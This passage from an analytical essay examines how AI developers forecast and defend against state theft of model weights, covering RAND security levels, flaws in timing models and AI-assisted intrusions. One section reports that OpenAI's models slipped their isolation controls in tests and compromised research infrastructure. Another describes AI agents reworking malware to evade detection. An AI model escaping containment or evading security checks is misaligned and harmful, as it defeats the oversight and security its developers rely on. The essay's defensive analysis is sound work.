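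The experts agreed less about OC4 and OC5 operations than about weaker ones, so the scores are least certain for the attackers that matter most here.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later extended the framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI models. They call it "descriptive rather than prescriptive". It describes what protection a developer would probably need if it wanted to secure a given insight against a given class of attacker, again without specifying a deadline.

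Developers may still calculate time-to-compromise figures privately. Outsiders would have trouble finding out, since Anthropic limits what it publishes about its security controls, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The dangers below are therefore those a developer would face if it used such figures. This section presents no evidence that any developer has made these mistakes.

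### What SL4 and SL5 require, and where developers stand

SL4 and SL5 should stop OC4 and OC5 operations, respectively. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting algorithmic insights at these levels will require isolated facilities shielded against stray electronic signals, government-standard vetting of staff, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Some of these measures may be impossible without a government's help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise developers who might need such protection to start planning the slowest parts now, even if completing them takes years.

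RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for running trained models at SL5. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, uses links that can physically carry data in only one direction, and relies on mathematical proofs that critical components behave as specified. RAND says developers could build such a centre today with proven technology. But the centre would have limited connectivity and fixed software, so RAND recommends it for uses such as national security and emergency response, not for general use.

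Current security seems to be well below this. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, says two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3, which should keep out criminal groups but not skilled government hackers. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, told the Financial Times that they are "not even fully" at SL3.

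Anthropic disputed this account, saying that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's systems, according to AsiaOne. The objection is reasonable, because an outside reviewer can miss a company's secret defences. But Faisal reports that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, described state attackers who use new chains of zero-day exploits as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said that no frontier developer meets that standard. The disagreement over Anthropic therefore seems to be about how close the company is to SL3, not whether it has reached SL4.

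A company rated below SL4 shouldn't count on stopping an OC4 operation, but the rating doesn't indicate whether the operation would take a month or two years. A planner who needs a date may therefore be tempted to add a timing model.

### Treating the mean as a guaranteed delay

Suppose the developer's model puts the mean time to steal the weights at 180 days, as before. The developer has much less than six months to prepare new defences if it will accept only a small chance of theft before they are ready. It has about 45 days if it will accept a 5% chance, and 24 days if it will accept only 1%.

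The mean also describes a single operation. RAND warns that its feasibility scores do too, and that at least one success is more probable when many operations are likely. If four teams attempt the theft independently, each with the same 180-day mean, the chance that at least one succeeds by day 90 is 61%, compared with 21% for one team.

A planner can avoid this mistake without a better model by asking how likely theft is before a particular date and how many attackers are assumed in the figure.

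### Starting the clock after the attacker has access

Security teams naturally measure time from when they learn of a problem, which leaves out how long they were exposed before that. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for sending requests to Anthropic's models. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes, but the route had already been open for several weeks. The contractors took no model weights, and nothing suggests that a state was involved.

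RAND notes that most advanced persistent threats last for years before anyone discovers them. A forecast that assumes the attacker is still outside the network today may therefore start at the wrong step. It will also exaggerate the value of perimeter defences.

Suppose the developer doubles the mean time to gain a foothold, from 60 to 120 days. For an outsider, the chance of theft within 90 days falls from 21% to 13%, a cut of about two-fifths. For an attacker who already has a foothold, it stays at 47%. If the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that an attacker is already inside, the overall chance falls from 29% to 23%, a cut of only a fifth.

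AI agents may give attackers another way to start inside a network. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models, during internal cybersecurity tests, got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its research infrastructure. No state directed the models, but a state that could take over an agent already working inside a developer's network might skip the initial break-in.

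### Choosing too short a horizon

Companies often plan by the quarter or the year, while an OC5 operation can last for several years. Which defence looks best can depend on the planning horizon.

The next table compares two defenses against the weight theft. One doubles the time every step takes. The other adds monitoring that finds the attacker after a year on average and ends the attack.

| Defence | Theft within 90 days | Within 1 year | Within 3 years |
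|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 21% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| Every step takes twice as long | 5% | 60% | 99% |
| Monitoring that ends the attack | 18% | 62% | 64% |

Slowing the attacker is clearly better than the monitoring over 90 days. The two are about equal over a year, and the monitoring is much better over three years. A developer that reviews its security every quarter could keep choosing delay because each choice would look right at the time.

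The advantage of monitoring depends on detection ending the attack. If the attacker starts again from outside after each eviction, the chance of theft within two years is 99% with monitoring, compared with 93% with slowing every step.

A developer that will retire a model in six months, or move its weights to a more secure data centre by then, has good reason to assess risk over a six-month horizon. But using the company's budget cycle as the horizon is a mistake when the weights will remain worth stealing for longer.

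### Ranking defences against an attacker who doesn't react

A model with fixed attack timing can make the worse of two policies look better, as it did with the regular password resets. The same can happen with defences against copying.

The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, and RAND notes that their size makes theft easier to notice. Suppose the weights take up 4 terabytes and a thief would normally copy 1 terabyte a day. The developer can install an alarm that sounds if more than 100 gigabytes leave the weight store in a day, or run random inspections that have a 5% chance per day of noticing any unauthorised copying.

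| Defence | Chance of catching a thief who copies at full speed | Chance of catching a thief who adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 100% | 0% |
| Random inspections | 19% | 19% |
| Both | 100% | 87% |

The alarm always catches a thief who copies at full speed, so the inspections add nothing against that thief. But a thief who knows the limit can copy 100 gigabytes a day and finish in 40 days without setting off the alarm.

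Inspections alone catch only 19% of thieves, because without an alarm a thief can work at full speed and finish in four days. With both defences, staying under the alarm's limit exposes the thief to 40 days of inspections. A developer that tested each defence against the full-speed thief would probably have bought only the alarm.

Here a patient attacker can still get past the alarm, but only by taking longer over the theft. That delay helps the defender only if someone else is looking for the attacker.

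### The case for "what if" questions

Modellers have a good reply to some of these criticisms. Arnold and colleagues concede that realistic timing data are hard to get and that attackers behave "notoriously unpredictably". They defend their method as a quick way to answer "what if" questions, such as how the result would change if one step became slower, and to identify which inputs matter most.

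Comparing options this way works well when an error affects them all in the same way. In the weight theft, doubling the time to reach the weight store adds 90 days to the mean, which is a larger gain than doubling the time for either of the other steps. If every step takes half as long as the developer thinks, doubling that step adds only 45 days, but it is still the most useful of the three changes.

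Time-to-compromise figures are less useful for comparing options when the error affects some options more than others. If an attacker already has a foothold, the time needed to gain one is irrelevant.

Waiting can have the same effect. In the earlier example, the attacker spent 150 days on the first two steps, waited 400 days for a better model, which was ready on day 550, and finished the theft on day 580. If the developer had made the first two steps take twice as long, the attacker would have reached the store on day 300, waited only 250 days, and still finished on day 580. In a timing model, the defence would appear to add 150 days of delay when it had added none. It might still have helped, because attackers are usually easier to notice while they are working than while they are waiting.

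Pekaric and colleagues also rely on comparisons, but automate more of the process. Their tool, SAFT-GT, passes each new estimate of a drone's mean time to failure to the drone's control system, which can reconfigure itself in response. They acknowledge that the chance that someone exploits a flaw can change when a patch appears or attackers' incentives shift.

SAFT-GT leaves out profiles of attackers' motives, abilities and habits. Pekaric and colleagues sensibly point out that experts have to write these profiles by hand and that inaccurate ones could create a false sense of security. But even without profiles, the model still assumes a particular kind of attacker, one who continues at the same rate whichever configuration the drone adopts.

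That may be acceptable for known software flaws that many unconnected attackers try to exploit, but it could be a serious mistake for a state studying one target. When Pekaric and colleagues presented the tool to seven researchers, one pointed out that a system that changes itself gives attackers new ways to influence its behaviour. An attacker who learned the drone's rule for reconfiguring could try to trigger a change to a weaker setup. Six of the seven were neutral about the tool's overall applicability.

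Comparisons are most dependable for changes that only remove options from the attacker. RAND lists spare, less secure copies of sensitive data as one way to steal weights. Deleting a spare copy can't improve the attacker's best chance of success, however the attacker responds, although it might change the date of the attack. Moving guards from one entrance to another removes one option and adds another, so the developer can't judge the move without considering which entrance the attacker would choose.

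### How long stolen weights stay valuable

Stolen military plans may stay useful to a state for a decade, but model weights go out of date much faster. If a comparable model becomes free to download about three months after a new one is released, a thief who waits that long to copy the new model would gain very little by stealing it.

Rebuilding an older model also takes less computing power over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a finding that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a fall of almost two-thirds in a year.

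This limits how patient an attacker can be about the theft itself. According to Faisal, the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of decrypting it later. That approach makes much more sense for diplomatic secrets that will still matter in ten years than for an encrypted copy of this year's model.

A short shelf life makes access gained before release more valuable. If the weights lose their value steadily over the 90 days after a model's release, an attacker who starts outside the network on release day can expect to gain 7% of the initial value, while one who is already at the weight store can expect to gain 68%. Because hidden access is then worth about ten times as much as starting from outside, a state that wants new models has good reason to break in long before they exist.

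Once inside, the attacker may still wait for the next release. Suppose the next model is due in 60 days and will be worth twice as much as the current one, and that copying either would end the attacker's access. Waiting is worthwhile if the access has more than a 50% chance of lasting 60 days. If the risk of detection is constant, this requires an average time to detection of more than about 87 days. If defenders take a year on average to detect an intruder, waiting is the better choice.

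An intruder's wait before stealing a model should therefore be closer to the time between releases than to the five years that Volt Typhoon kept access to some networks. The access can still last for years, because each new model makes it valuable again. During that time, an intruder can collect algorithmic insights, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think could save a rival years of work.

Some weights might stay valuable for longer than three months. Stealing an unreleased model could give a rival a larger lead. A state might also want the weights of an older model to look for weaknesses in products that still use it. Those weights would keep some value until the developer withdrew the model.

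### Intrusions run by AI

AI could reduce the time attackers spend working without changing how long they choose to wait. In the example with the 400-day wait, waiting accounts for 69% of the 580 days. If AI cut the 180 days of work to 18, that share would rise to 96%. Measurements of how long attack steps take would then be almost useless for predicting the date of compromise.

Recent cases support the first part of this argument. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they went from first access to bulk theft in hours. An affiliate also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations'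 systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

These criminals seem to have had little reason to wait. Once they had access, they typically went straight for customer data they could use for extortion. AI shortened their whole attack, so waiting by choice doesn't account for a larger share of the elapsed time than before.

The Russian espionage case that Anthropic reported is closer to the patient, adaptive state-level attackers considered here. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, which broke into Microsoft's email. The group's AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware, then modified and rebuilt any detected malware until the products missed it. A model that adds a fixed delay after each detection, based on how long human programmers used to take to rework malware, would overestimate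 how much time a new detection rule gives the defender.

In most of the operations Anthropic describes, people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data, while AI did much of the work in between. This fits the idea that human choices will account for more of the timing as the technical work gets faster. But Anthropic doesn't separate working time from waiting time for each victim, so its account can't confirm this.

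Two other reports from 2026 concern speed and skill more than patience. AsiaOne says US officials suspect hackers tied to China of using an AI tool called Artex to breach several government agencies. The tool can attack many organisations in rapid succession, but the report doesn't include how long any intrusion lasted. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how three researchers in India broke into OpenAI with the help of Claude. They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme (Rao, 2026, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*), so they had good reason to report what they found quickly.

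Anthropic's cases are also a poor source of evidence about attackers who wait, because the company can observe an attacker only while the attacker uses Claude. An intruder who has finished breaking in and is saving the access for later may have no reason to use Claude.

AI may also shorten the time attackers spend waiting. OpenAI argues that the same advances can help defenders find flaws and detect intrusions at a previously impossible scale. If defenders find hidden access sooner, attackers who notice this will have less reason to save it for later. Waiting time could then fall along with working time, so its share of the total might not rise.

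### Planning for several kinds of attacker

A developer can avoid some of these problems by making a separate forecast for each class of attacker. In the earlier mixture of attackers, half were strong and needed 10 days on average, while half were weak and needed 350. Suppose a new defence doubles the time the weak attackers need and doesn't affect the strong ones. The overall mean rises from 180 days to 355, but the chance of a compromise within 30 days falls only from 52% to 50%. Separate forecasts would show that the defence does nothing against the strong attackers.

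RAND's levels already separate attackers in this way, but they don't specify how an OC5 team would behave, and two teams with the same budget might follow very different plans. People who have worked in intelligence may be able to suggest realistic plans. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that AI developers have begun hiring such people.

Developers can also run assumed-breach exercises, in which a test team starts with access that a real intruder might have, such as an employee's account. They can then measure how far the team gets and whether anyone notices, without estimating when the first break-in would happen. One team could go straight for the model weights, while another could do nothing for three months and then act on a holiday weekend. A single exercise can reveal that a defence works only against attackers who act quickly,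 though it can't provide a reliable rate.

For decisions that do need probabilities, the developer can calculate a range of them across several attacker strategies. The next table gives each attacker's chance of stealing the weights within a year. Under current defences, detection takes a year on average. The developer can afford either to double the time an outsider needs to gain a foothold or to halve the time to detection. The last attacker waits for a moment that comes once every three years on average. Both attackers who start at the store give up if caught.

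| Attacker | Current defences | Harder to break in | Faster detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts outside, gives up if caught | 62% | 51% | 43% |
| Starts outside, tries again if caught | 87% | 73% | 81% |
| Already at the store, copies at once | 92% | 92% | 86% |
| Already at the store, waits for the right moment | 16% | 16% | 11% |

A single forecast would hide most of these differences between attackers. Faster detection works better against three of them, but making it harder to break in works better against the outsider who keeps trying. The developer has to decide which attackers worry it most. Searching its own network could help it decide, because making it harder to break in does nothing about an attacker already at the store.

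Each row still assumes that the attacker keeps to the same strategy whichever defence the developer chooses. The developer can check whether that is plausible for the attacker who waits. Under current defences, waiting is worthwhile if the weights would be worth more than four times as much at the right moment as they are now. With faster detection, they would have to be worth more than seven times as much.

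An attacker waiting for weights worth five times as much as the current ones should stop waiting if it notices that detection has become faster. The chance of theft within a year would then rise from 16% to 86%, but the attacker would get less valuable weights. If the attacker's gain equals the developer's loss, the average loss would still fall by about a quarter, so the developer should install the faster detection despite the higher chance of theft that year.
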